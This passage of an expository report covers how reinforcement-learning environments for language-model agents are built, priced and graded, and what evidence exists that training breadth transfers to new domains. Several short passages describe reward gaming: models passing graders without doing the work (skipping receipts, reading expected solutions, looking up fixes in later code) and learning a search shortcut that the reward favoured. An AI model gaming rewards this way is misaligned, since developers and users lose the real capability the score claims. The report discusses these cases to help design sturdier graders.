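| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
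| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

In the first five rows, where the teacher was an RL specialist, the student gained 5.6 points on average and finished half a point above its teachers, so one model can evidently hold several specialists' skills with very little interference between them. The student did worse in web research, where the teacher came from supervised fine-tuning, and closed less than a third of the gap with its teacher. For science and creative writing, Xiaomi used the student's own earlier version as the teacher, which should have held performance steady, but the writing score still fell by 3.9 points.

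A student model that only matches the specialists it was distilled from has gained almost nothing from combining them. Distilling specialists into one model can therefore make it good at many things without any transfer between domains, so its breadth isn't evidence for the comparison with GPT-2. That breadth fits the more commercial view that developers can cover fields one at a time, in order of value.

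The method would need hundreds of RL runs to cover hundreds of domains, unless the developer grouped related fields under one teacher. The developer also has to decide which teacher marks each prompt. This is easy for a geometry problem, but a request to write a program that audits a company's accounts could go to a coding teacher or an accounting teacher.

Developers can also combine the methods. After training on search alone damaged its model, Tencent trained four specialist models, in mathematics, coding, logic and science. It then trained on batches that mixed search tasks, scored in the usual way, with general questions, for which the specialists scored each token. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* reports that the resulting model searched well and beat the original Hunyuan3 on a range of general tests.

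### Using gradients to choose the next domain

A developer who mixes domains has to decide how much of each to include. *Transferability for General Reasoning* proposes Transfer-Aware Curriculum (TAC), a method that adjusts these shares during training. Each training step uses tasks from one domain, and TAC gives every domain a score that combines two measures.

Learnability is the average size of the advantages in a domain, ignoring their sign, so it is larger when groups contain both successes and failures. Transferability measures how well a domain's recent gradients line up with those of the other domains. TAC compresses the gradient of the model's last four layers into 4,096 numbers and keeps a running average for each domain. Every two steps it computes the cosine similarity of each pair of domains, which is the dot product after both lists of numbers have been scaled to length 1. It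 averages each domain's similarities with the others and rescales the results, so that the domain that lines up worst gets about 0 and the best about 1. For a domain *m* with learnability *L* and transferability *T*, the score is

$$S_m = 0.2\,L_m + 0.8\,T_m$$

TAC picks domains with higher scores more often and gives a bonus to domains it has rarely picked. It reuses gradients that training already produces, so it adds less than 1% to training time.

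The researchers used 1,000 questions per domain and compared TAC with random mixing, the mathematics-first schedule, and an earlier method based only on learnability. The table gives each method's average score across the six domains, in per cent, from three training runs per method.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| Random mixing | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics first | 32.0 | 29.7 |
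| Learnability only | 32.1 | 28.5 |
| TAC | 33.9 | 31.3 |

TAC scored 2.1 points higher than random mixing on both models, a modest gain compared with the 14 and 7 points that random mixing had added. About two fifths of the Qwen model's gain came from one set of logic-grid puzzles, where random mixing's scores varied widely between runs. When the researchers gave some domains three times as many questions as others, TAC still beat random mixing on the Qwen model, 32.7% to 30.8%.

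The learnability-only method focused too heavily on science. Science questions produced large advantages early on, and by about step 60 the method was using half its steps on them. TAC moved on to questions about tables, whose gradients aligned with those for science, logic and simulation. It used the fewest steps on mathematics, which developers usually favour, because the mathematics gradients aligned poorly with those of all the other domains. Results were similar in separate runs on single domains, where training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points and training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0. The researchers think pre-training had already covered mathematics and code so thoroughly that further training on them improves skills the other domains don't share.

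Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so as a measure of transfer it can't represent help that goes mainly one way. Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics and code benefit from training in other domains much more than logic or tables do. In the TAC experiment, too, the Llama model's score on the MATH set rose from 41.9% with random mixing to 46.9% with TAC, although TAC gives mathematics a smaller share of the steps.

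The researchers also report that random mixing beat every single-domain run in all six domains, including the one each run had trained on. However, the mixture had 6,000 questions and each single-domain run had only 1,000, so some of the advantage may have come from the additional training.

All the tests belonged to the six training domains, so the experiment doesn't show whether TAC helps on new ones. TAC also wouldn't be simple to use with hundreds of domains. It begins each pass through the data by visiting every domain five times, which takes 30 steps with six domains and would take 1,500 with 300. After that, it would return to a typical domain only about once every 300 steps, so its record of that domain's gradient would be out of date.

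### What it means to add environments

Developers who say they have scaled up their environments don't always make clear what they have increased. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between collecting more rollouts on the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and adding environments with different rules. The rules here are the actions available, how the environment responds to them, what the model can observe, and what feedback it gets.

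In Corecraft, the simulated computer retailer, making 64 attempts at the product-recall task instead of 16 gives more rollouts. A new request to find overdue refunds, using the same records and 23 tools, is another task. A simulated hospital with its own booking system, where a cancelled appointment frees a slot for someone else, is a new environment.

Zhang and colleagues count two environments as different only if an agent could tell them apart by acting in them. Their measure of the distance between environments *E* and *E′* is

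$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

Here *z* is the record of the agent's observations, actions and feedback over *H* steps, π is a way of behaving, and *D* is a distance between two probability distributions. The formula uses the π that makes this distance largest. If the largest distance is zero, the two environments differ only in their internal code, and a developer gains no breadth by adding the second.

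This position paper argues that more rollouts and tasks make a model competent under one set of rules, but that it learns to adapt to an unfamiliar system only by training on new rules. The paper offers a definition and an argument, which other people's experiments would have to test.

Some large counts are smaller under this definition. Xiaomi's coding agent had the same three tools in every repository, which let it run a command, edit text, or declare itself finished. Most of its roughly 120,000 environments would probably count as tasks under one set of rules, though this is debatable because projects respond differently to the same command.

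But the definition can also inflate a count of environments. Renaming every command in a program creates a new environment. An agent that depends on exact names might learn something from it, but the work would be the same.

### Experiments that vary breadth

To measure the effect of breadth itself, researchers have to add environments while keeping the amount of training the same. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, came close to this. The researchers built four environments around short Python functions. In the first, called induction, the model writes a function that fits a description and some examples. In the second, it finds an input that produces a given output. In the third, it predicts the output for a given input, and in the fourth, it looks for an input that makes a test fail.

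One study trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 generated problems, either all from the induction environment or 5,000 from each of four environments. Training on four environments gave clearly better scores on two held-out sets of mathematics problems than training on one. On LiveCodeBench, the test most similar to the training problems, the four-environment model was slightly less likely than the induction-only model to solve a problem in one attempt, but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts.

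Training on the four-environment mixture also led to better results on the mathematics tests than training on 25,000 real programming contest problems, including for Llama3.1-8B. The researchers published these results as training curves without stating the size of the differences, so readers can't compare the benefit with that of, for example, using a larger model.

Increasing the number of real contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000 did not bring a proportional gain on Qwen3-8B. With the same total amount of training, adding 20,000 generated problems to the original 25,000 gave better scores on most of the programming measures than using the 81,000 real ones.

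This is the cleanest evidence here that variety helps, because the main comparison held the number of problems constant. However, all four environments belong to one domain, programming, and the benefit may have come from three particular environments rather than from having four. Predicting a function's output means following a calculation step by step, which is good practice for mathematics, and 20,000 problems of that kind alone might have worked as well. Sancaktar and colleagues also noticed that the induction-only model overfitted to easy problems and the mixed one didn't, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the result.

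*RLVE* (2025) uses a much larger collection of 400 hand-written environments, each a program that generates problems and checks the answers. When the model does well at the current difficulty level, the program starts to produce harder problems. This adjustment keeps the pass rate away from 0% and 100%. Training on larger subsets of the collection consistently improved performance on environments outside the training set.

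In their best-known result, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, already among the strongest reasoning models of its size, on all 400 environments. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing its original RL training instead, with more than three times as much compute, raised the average by only 0.49 points.

The gap is large, but *RLVE* changed several things at once. Its problems were new to the model, adapted in difficulty, and came from 400 sources. The model had already trained on the original data for a long time, so it may have had little left to learn from it. A fairer test of breadth would compare 400 adaptive environments with 10, using equal compute and the same six tests. The finding about larger subsets is closer to that, so it is better evidence that training on more domains helps on new ones. Still, these environments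 pose self-contained problems with checkable answers, so they resemble Reasoning Gym's tasks more than office work.

### From ten environments to two thousand

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, tested training across many environments more like office software. They automatically generated 1,978 environments, each with a database and tools for reading or changing it, for a total of 19,822 tools. They took the themes from real software services, tool documentation and product plans.

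Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments, and tested it on parts of three existing benchmarks for agents: database work in MCP-Mark, web search and multi-turn tool use in BFCL, and airline customer service in τ²-Bench. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. The biggest improvements came between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, and scores rose more slowly after that.

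The full rise of 20.1 points overstates the gain from RL on more environments. The starting scores match those of the original Qwen3-8B, but the researchers fine-tuned their model on 40,000 examples written by a stronger ByteDance model before starting RL. The first part of the curve therefore seems to include the effect of this fine-tuning, and the increase from 10 environments upwards is a better measure of the effect of adding environments.

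Half of the average gain came from web search, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. Database work rose from 4.8% to 19.9%. The finished 8B model had mixed results on other tasks. It went from 0% to about 4% on MCP-Mark's GitHub and Notion tasks, and stayed at 4% on browser automation. Its scores fell on two sets of simpler tool calls in BFCL, one of them by 7 points. The paper gives the model's average on τ²-Bench as 61.8%, but its scores on the three parts average 54.6%. The untrained model averaged 26.2%.

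The meaning of the curve also depends on how many tasks each run used. The researchers used about 5,000 tasks for RL, or two to three per environment if they used the whole collection. If the total was the same in every run, the run with 10 environments had about 500 tasks in each, and the curve shows the effect of spreading practice across more environments. If the total grew with the number of environments, the curve also includes the effect of extra practice.

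Dong and colleagues also tested their 14B model on fresh tasks, had another model diagnose the failures, and generated new training tasks to target them. One round raised the database score in MCP-Mark from 29.5% to 36.3%, and a second raised it to 38.1%. Gains on the other two benchmarks were 2 to 3 points in the first round and 1 to 2 in the second. These gains fit Microsoft's expectation, in its work on computer-use agents, that repairing weaknesses would help more than adding more applications. However, both rounds included extra RL, so a control run with the same number of untargeted tasks would be needed to tell how much the targeting mattered.

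### Why developers' own results can't isolate breadth

The controlled experiments compared narrower with broader training in models with at most 8 billion parameters. Some developers report transfer in much larger models. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters (15 billion active per token), as a coding agent across about 120,000 environments. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* says that this improved the model on software repair, other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning, and concludes that agent training develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities."

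If Xiaomi is right, this is more encouraging than the results for small agents. But the claim covers extensive training in only one domain, so we can't infer from it what a second or a hundredth domain would add. Xiaomi later trained separate teachers for mathematics and search, so the improvement evidently wasn't large enough to replace direct training in those fields.

The claim also lacks a comparison run. A model that starts from supervised fine-tuning may improve on many tests after any long RL run, because it learns to think for longer or check its answers. An ablation, which repeats the training with one ingredient changed, could rule this out. For example, Xiaomi could have trained a second copy on mathematics with the same amount of compute. If that copy had improved as much at general reasoning, the improvement would not have been specific to the coding environments.

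Comparing one model with its predecessor is even less informative. For V3.2, DeepSeek changed the attention mechanism, raised post-training compute to more than 10% of pre-training compute, and added over 1,800 generated environments. Any of these changes could have improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, and their effects may depend on each other. Extra environments, for example, help little without the compute to train on them.

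Even a proper ablation can mislead if it removes half of the environments along with all their training, because the smaller run then has both fewer domains and less practice. To measure the effect of breadth, the developer has to give the remaining environments more rollouts or tasks until both runs use the same compute. For a frontier model, this means paying for a second large RL run just to learn how much variety helped the first. Few companies have much reason to do this, and those that do it have good reason not to publish the result.

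### How far the curves extend

Researchers have plotted held-out performance against the number of environments, using up to 400 puzzle environments and nearly 2,000 with simulated tools. In both cases, performance was still improving at the largest number. None of these studies measured how performance changes with the number of fields of work.

Agent-World sorts its environments into 20 broad categories and 50 narrower ones. If the broad categories were equal in size and the researchers drew environments at random, 10 environments would cover about 8 of them and 100 would cover nearly all 20. The large improvement between 100 and 500 environments would then have come mostly from more variety within categories the model had already trained on. This suggests that adding environments can help a developer improve a model in fields it already covers, but it doesn't show how well the model would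 do in a new category.

Whether the curve flattens depends on the scale of its horizontal axis. Going from 10 to 100 environments takes 3.3 doublings, while going from 500 to 1,978 takes only two. If every doubling added the same number of points, the last stretch would still add about 40% less than the first. Smaller gains after 500 are therefore compatible with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, the kind of regularity that Amodei describes for RL compute. But developers pay for each environment, and on such a line each further improvement of the same size requires twice as many new environments as the last. That is affordable if a program generates them but very expensive if experts build them by hand.

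These curves don't yet show anything like the "GPT-3 moment" that Mechanize predicted. After training on almost 2,000 environments, the 8B model scored 8.9% on MCP-Mark as a whole, compared with 53.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. That is weak evidence against the prediction, because the run used a small model and about 5,000 tasks, far short of the scale Mechanize has in mind.

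## Building the environments: cost, quality control and automatic generation

A laboratory probably needs several hundred thousand tasks to train a model on hundreds of fields. Faulty tasks waste compute or teach the model bad habits. Programs can already generate some kinds of task for almost nothing, but other kinds take a professional many hours to create, and people in the business say that checking the work is harder than finding someone to do it.

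### From a workflow to a finished task

Expense reports are a simple example of how a supplier builds an environment. The supplier first looks for work that current models do badly but not hopelessly. In Mechanize's 2026 discussion of training data, Erdil recommends trying a model on various tasks and noticing where it fails. Suppose models can fill in an expense form but make mistakes when a trip includes personal spending or receipts in another currency.

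Engineers then build a copy of the expense software. They can leave out features that no task needs, but spending limits, manager approvals and error messages have to work as they do in the real product. They also fill the database with employees, trips, receipts and old reports that agree with one another. Dates and exchange rates have to stay fixed so that a task has the same answer on every attempt.

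An accountant writes the tasks. One task might ask the model to file the expenses for Maria's March trip to Lyon and leave out anything personal. The grader can compare the database before and after the attempt to check that there is exactly one new report, with the right five receipts and total. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a later SemiAnalysis study, that contractors from the relevant profession often also write the expected solution and specify the reward.

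A second accountant then does the task from the prompt alone. If she includes a hotel breakfast that the first accountant left out, either the prompt is ambiguous or the grader is wrong. This check is especially important when every model fails, because otherwise the supplier can't tell whether the task is hard or impossible.

The supplier also has to look for ways a model could earn the reward without doing the work. It might enter the right total and attach no receipts, or find the expected solution in a file it can read. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned coding models that could look up the fix in later versions of a repository. Another said making a grader robust takes many iterations. After each change to the grader, the supplier has to confirm that it still accepts honest solutions.

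Finally, the supplier measures how often current models pass the task, and packages the application so the laboratory can start many identical copies and reset each one after use. According to Kourabi and Patel, the infrastructure behind the Chinese model Kimi can run more than 10,000 environments at once.

Most of these steps require someone to judge whether another person's work is correct. Barber and Denain conclude that the main constraint on the industry is keeping quality up as volume grows. One founder told them that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them is. Contractors may, for example, secretly use a chatbot to write their tasks. A researcher at an AI lab complained that many suppliers let a model write their website clones, which are then too buggy to use.

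### What laboratories pay

The prices in the table come from Barber and Denain's 18 interviews in early 2026, except the price of a website, which comes from SemiAnalysis.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and rarely as much as $20,000 |
| Replica of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
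| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The premium for exclusive use is roughly the revenue a supplier would give up if it could otherwise sell to four or five laboratories. Replicas are cheap compared with tasks because a laboratory pays for each replica once and can reuse it for later models. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI had bought hundreds of websites by January 2026. At $20,000 each, these would cost several million dollars.

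They counted more than 35 environment suppliers, most with fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers. They think that Anthropic buys from over a dozen of them, partly to make them compete on price, and that OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more in total and is building its own team. Google already owns Sheets, Docs and Maps, so it has less need to pay for copies of them.

Investment in suppliers grew during 2026. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July from investors who included people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Halluminate, the nine-person company that simulates financial work, raised $30 million in October. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said it was profitable and had mid-eight-figure annualised revenue (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*).

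The largest figures are for Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. It bought the environment builder Deeptune in July and said it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue, as Lazarus (2026) reported in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. Asianet Newsable's later report, *Nvidia Reportedly Explores Stake in AI Data Provider Mercor At $20B Valuation*, describes the $2 billion as gross revenue, so it presumably includes the money Mercor passes on to its experts. It also covers other kinds of data besides environments. In November, investors valued the company at $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). These figures are good evidence of demand, but we can't tell from them whether the price of a task has risen or fallen since the start of the year.

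Estimates of what one laboratory spends on environments differ widely. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year, and Wing expected laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic were spending $90 million, fivefold growth would bring that to $450 million, less than half of $1 billion. Wing has invested in Bespoke Labs and would gain from making the market look large, so its lower estimate deserves some weight.

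Either amount is small compared with the cost of compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026, roughly double the year before. A billion dollars spent on environments would be about 5% of that $19 billion. However, the two figures are for different companies, and the $19 billion also covers pre-training and experiments, so environments are probably a larger share of a laboratory's spending on RL alone.

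### How much compute one task uses

The price worth paying for a task depends on how much compute the laboratory will spend training on it. Erdil and colleagues based their August 2025 estimate of $2,400 on rollouts of 500,000 tokens, valued at the $15 per million that xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model, so that one rollout costs $7.50. They then assumed 64 rollouts each time the task is used, and five uses across research and production runs:

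$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 \times 5 = \$2{,}400$$

The rollout length was a forecast. Frontier tasks at the time took about 100,000 tokens, which would give a total of $480. Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing about fivefold a year.

Greenblatt's estimate for a hard software engineering task was much lower, at $10 to $1,000. He assumed 100 to 1,000 rollouts, a range that includes the 320 in Erdil's calculation, but only $0.10 to $1 for each. He expected laboratories to train on many shorter tasks, and noted that customers can easily pay three times what the compute costs the company. Correcting for that alone would cut the $2,400 estimate to $800. Erdil and colleagues used the customer price because a laboratory can't sell a chip's output while training on it. That price is right if customers would have bought all the compute, but too high if some of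 it would have stood idle.

How much to spend on task quality depends on which of the two estimates applies. Suppose a laboratory can choose between a rough task for $200 and a careful one for $1,500. With $2,400 of compute, the totals are $2,600 and $3,900, so the careful task is the better purchase if the model learns more than one and a half times as much from it. With $100 of compute, the totals are $300 and $1,600, so the model would have to learn more than five times as much from the careful task.

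Barber and Denain's interviews found that most tasks cost less than the few thousand dollars Erdil and colleagues had predicted. In the Mechanize discussion, about a year after the prediction, the engineer Stephen Yang said that laboratories buy very large numbers of cheaper environments for training and spend more per task on evaluations. Erdil added that a typical run uses each task only a couple of times because repetition gives the model too little variety. The prediction by Mechanize's founders may still be right for the most complex tasks, but it doesn't seem to describe typical ones.

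### The cost of 300 domains

At the usual prices, 1,000 tasks in each of 300 domains would cost between

$$300 \times 1{,}000 \times \$200 = \$60\text{ million}$$

and

$$300 \times 1{,}000 \times \$2{,}000 = \$600\text{ million}$$

The larger sum is about 3% of OpenAI's projected compute spending, so the biggest laboratories could afford it. But it leaves out several costs.

The tasks need replicas of real software to run in. If each domain required five ordinary applications and one complex product, the replicas would add $400,000 per domain, or $120 million in all. Exclusive rights to the tasks would raise their cost to between $240 million and $3 billion. The compute for training on 300,000 tasks would cost $720 million by Erdil's estimate, or $3 million to $300 million by Greenblatt's.

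A thousand tasks may also be too few. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 24,667 tasks for its coding agent alone. A laboratory that wanted that many in every domain would need 7.4 million tasks, which would cost between $1.5 billion and $15 billion. It would need fewer if training in some domains helped with others.

The sum also reflects little of the effort of organising the work. If each of the 300,000 tasks took ten hours of expert time, the total would be 3 million hours, or the work of 1,500 people full time for a year. Hiring them should be possible, since that is only five people per domain, but the laboratory or its suppliers would have to run 300 small teams, each with someone who can tell whether the others' work is right.

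### Keeping tasks at the right difficulty

Tasks also wear out as models improve, because a group of rollouts has to contain both successes and failures to be useful. If each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *G* contains at least one success with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^G$$

If a model passes a task 2% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has about a 15% chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 64 has about a 73% chance. A task that is useful to a laboratory that uses large groups may therefore provide no training signal on most passes through the data to a laboratory that uses small ones.

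Larger groups don't reduce the cost of each success. At a pass rate of 2%, the model needs an average of 50 rollouts per success. At Erdil's figure of $7.50 per rollout, each success costs $375, compared with $37.50 at a pass rate of 20%. Making the task slightly easier, or doing some supervised training beforehand, can therefore save a lot of compute.

At the other end, a task with a 70% pass rate still produces both successes and failures in about 94% of groups of eight attempts. The interviewee who would drop such tasks presumably thinks the model has more to learn from harder ones. One person suggested to Barber and Denain that a good collection contains some tasks at 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%. The model can't learn from the 0% tasks yet, but they become useful once it has learned from the others.

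Measuring difficulty takes compute as well. For an RL run described in its Echoverse paper, Microsoft had the starting model try each task four times and kept the tasks it solved once, twice or three times. This filter takes little compute, but a task with a true pass rate of 2% has only about an 8% chance of being kept. It would therefore discard most of the hardest tasks that Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept.

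Wu told Shao that the complexity of Halluminate's environments has to double roughly every six to eight months to keep challenging frontier models. Over two years that would make them 8 to 16 times as complex, with more files, longer attempts and harder reasoning. Wu sells environments and benefits if customers keep replacing them, but environments do become too easy as models improve. A laboratory that paid $600 million for 300 domains would have to replace some of its environments with each generation of models.

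### DeepSeek's generated environments

DeepSeek had a model write environments, tasks and graders together for DeepSeek-V3.2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, but most of the prompts don't belong to those environments. About 50,000 are web research questions that agents wrote and checked with a real search engine, and about 31,000 are coding and calculation tasks that use real tools. The 1,827 generated environments account for 4,417 tasks, or about 5% of the total.

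The process starts with a category such as planning a trip. An agent collects data from the web, stores it in a database, and writes tools for looking things up. It then proposes a simple task and writes a program that solves it and another that checks the answer. The solving program may use only the tools, so a correct solution proves that a model with the same tools could do the task. The agent then makes the task harder step by step, rewriting both programs and adding tools where necessary. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

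In one example, the model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second day's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions takes a long search, but a program can check one quickly. Such tasks were hard enough to train on, since on a sample of 50, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5 62%.

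To test transfer, DeepSeek took a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning and applied RL on the generated tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three tests of tool use (τ²-Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe) whose environments had not appeared in training. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an earlier model with RL only in coding and search, did no better on these tests than the fine-tuned model had before RL.

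This is encouraging for automatic generation, since a few thousand automatically generated tasks improved results on software the model hadn't been trained on. It also suggests that training on coding and search doesn't provide everything an office agent needs, despite Xiaomi's report of broad gains from coding. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek published the gains as curves, and V3.2-Exp was a finished model rather than a second run with matched compute. The outside tests also involve calling tools and following rules, much like the training tasks, so they don't show that generated environments help with very different work.

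### Microsoft's Echoverse

Echoverse generates applications with graphical interfaces, including an email service, a bank, a health records system and a lodging marketplace. People write a few example scenarios, and agents expand them into a specification and a list of claims that a program or another agent can check, such as that a cancelled meeting disappears from both participants' calendars. Other agents write the application, test the claims and repair what fails, until at least 95% of the claims hold. Agents then write tasks about records that exist in the database and confirm that a user can complete them through the interface. People supervise the process and check its results.

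The lodging marketplace has 23 database tables and about 3,700 listings taken from public Airbnb data. When an agent books a room, the grader compares the resulting change in the database with the expected change. A language model makes the final comparison, but it isn't shown the attempt or the agent's account of it, so an agent can't pass by claiming success. The grader ignores additional changes. This is harmless if the agent also stars an email, but the rule, taken literally, would also pass an agent that made a second, unwanted bank transfer.

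Microsoft found many faults in the first versions of its environments. Agents couldn't work the control for the number of guests, which made many booking tasks impossible. In the forum application, after Microsoft repaired the interface and sped up loading, agents solved 36 of one set of 37 tasks, up from none. In the chat application, the graders no longer matched the data, so only 34% of the tasks could be graded. After Microsoft realigned the two, 99% could be. If these faults had remained, training would have treated correct behaviour as failure.

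The researchers also compared training on detailed and superficial simulations of two real websites. Training on the superficial version lowered the model's score on the recipe site Allrecipes from 80% to 75% and left it at 48% on the AI site Hugging Face. Training on the detailed version raised the scores to 85% and 65%. Each site had only a few dozen tasks, so the five-point changes on Allrecipes may each reflect just two tasks. The 17-point gain on Hugging Face is more convincing.

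Most of Echoverse's results, including the small model's overall rise to 67.1%, came from imitating GPT-5.4's successful attempts. In the separate RL run, further training on 353 tasks in five of the applications raised the score on 125 new tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%. The new tasks used applications the model had already trained on, so this result doesn't measure transfer to unfamiliar software.

The imitation experiments offer some evidence on variety. When the researchers increased the number of example attempts from 6,400 to about 20,000 in the same applications, scores on real websites stopped improving, going from 54.8% to 55.6% on WebVoyager and from 40.1% to 37.2% on Online-Mind2Web. Adding applications continued to help on WebVoyager, so the benefit there probably came from the new applications rather than the extra examples.

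Microsoft also built 100 versions of a date picker, the small calendar where a user chooses a date, and 200 versions of a search filter. Training on date pickers alone raised the model's score on unfamiliar filters from 62.8% to 82.1%, almost as much as training on filters did. Much of what the model learned was evidently how to operate web pages in general.

### Training in fictional worlds

Microsoft's and DeepSeek's generators rely on language models, which cost money to run and make mistakes. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds environments without language models. It invents a population, connects people by family and friendship, and writes an article about each person from a template. It then generates questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" The rules that produce each question also produce its exact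 answer, and a new world costs practically nothing.

They trained four models, with about 3 to 7 billion parameters, to answer 55,000 such questions by searching the articles. They tested the models on six question sets that require searching several documents. Five of the sets are about real people, places and events. The largest model's average F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference, rose from 25.5 to 48.4.

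Part of this gain probably came from learning how to use the search tool and present an answer. The researchers controlled for this by training the same models on 55,000 real questions about Wikipedia, with the same tool and format. On three older tests based on the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the smaller Qwen model averaged 56.7 after training on the real questions and 52.2 after training on the fictional worlds. On the three newer tests, the Qwen models did better after training on the fictional worlds, while the advantage of real data shrank for the other two models.

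Memorised facts may explain the difference. One pair of tests uses the same questions, with real things in one version and invented things in the other. Before training, the smaller Qwen model scored 8 points higher on the real version. Training on Wikipedia widened the gap to 11 points. Training in fictional worlds, where the model has to search for answers because it can't have read them beforehand, closed the gap.

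More complicated questions weren't always better. When Kabra and colleagues added details, such as asking for the friend *whose hobby is reading*, the models learned to paste the entire question into the search box. The unusual details led straight to the right article, so the models stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real questions. The answers were still exactly right, but the environment rewarded a habit that doesn't work elsewhere, which a developer could miss by checking only the grader.

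### What generators can't yet supply

Training on the fictional articles worked, although they look nothing like Wikipedia. Microsoft's superficial applications covered the right websites but gave little or no benefit. It is evidently more important for an environment to require the same steps as the real work and penalise the same mistakes than to look authentic. Generators can produce such environments when the rules of the work are explicit, as they are for a booking or a chain of family relationships.

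Variety is harder to guarantee. DeepSeek's agent needs a starting category of task, and Microsoft's agents need scenarios written by people. A language model can propose more of both, but its proposals reflect what people have written about a job, so they will tend to leave out the unrecorded habits of a particular workplace, which Dwarkesh Patel considers most of the job. RLVE's 400 puzzle generators and Agent-World's nearly 2,000 environments have the same limitation.

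Automatic checks can also miss errors when one model writes both the solution and the grader. If the model gets the tax treatment of a company car wrong, it can make the same mistake in both programs, and the grader will accept the wrong solution. A tax accountant would catch the mistake, but DeepSeek's requirement that a model solve the task might not, because another copy of the model could repeat it.

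The quality of professional work often can't be checked against a database entry. Shao describes a task from Halluminate's test in which the model has to mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The terms change during the task, and the model has to follow the latest instructions while leaving certain provisions alone. Practising deal professionals wrote and reviewed the tasks. A program could generate thousands of similar email threads, but someone who knows the work has to decide which omissions would ruin the deal and which nobody would notice.

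Nvidia relies heavily on synthetic data for its Nemotron models, but according to Asianet Newsable it also paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in one quarter for data from experts in law, finance and science. Kourabi and Patel report growing spending on photography, music and design, where taste matters and automated checks can cover very little.

Building environments increasingly needs people, even in coding, the easiest field to automate. One automated pipeline that Kourabi and Patel describe turned 450,000 proposed changes to public software into 21,336 usable tasks, a yield of about 5%. In the Mechanize discussion, Erdil said that such tasks, with precise instructions and the project's own tests, worked well a year earlier but are now too easy for the best models. Harder tasks leave more of the requirements unstated, as a manager would when asking for a new feature, so an engineer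 has to work out what a good result should include.

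## Designing rewards that resist gaming and work without a single right answer

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to write credit memos. In each task, the model receives three years of a packaging company's accounts, its current loan agreement and some emails, and must write a two-page memo on whether a bank should lend the company $20 million. Some parts of the memo have a right answer, such as the ratio of debt to operating profit. Others depend on judgement, such as how much weight to give the recent loss of a large customer. The developer could score the memos with exact checks, a rubric, a reward model or an expert, and each makes different mistakes.

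### Four graders for one memo

Exact checks, in which a program compares the figures in the memo with a reference, use the fewest resources. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such programs accept are correct. But the programs also reject 7 to 14% of correct answers on average, and 42 to 65% on general science questions. The usual reason is an unexpected format, as when a memo gives a profit of "4,200 thousand" and the reference is "$4.2 million". Exact checks also ignore everything except the figures, so a memo with perfect arithmetic can pass even if it recommends a ruinous loan.

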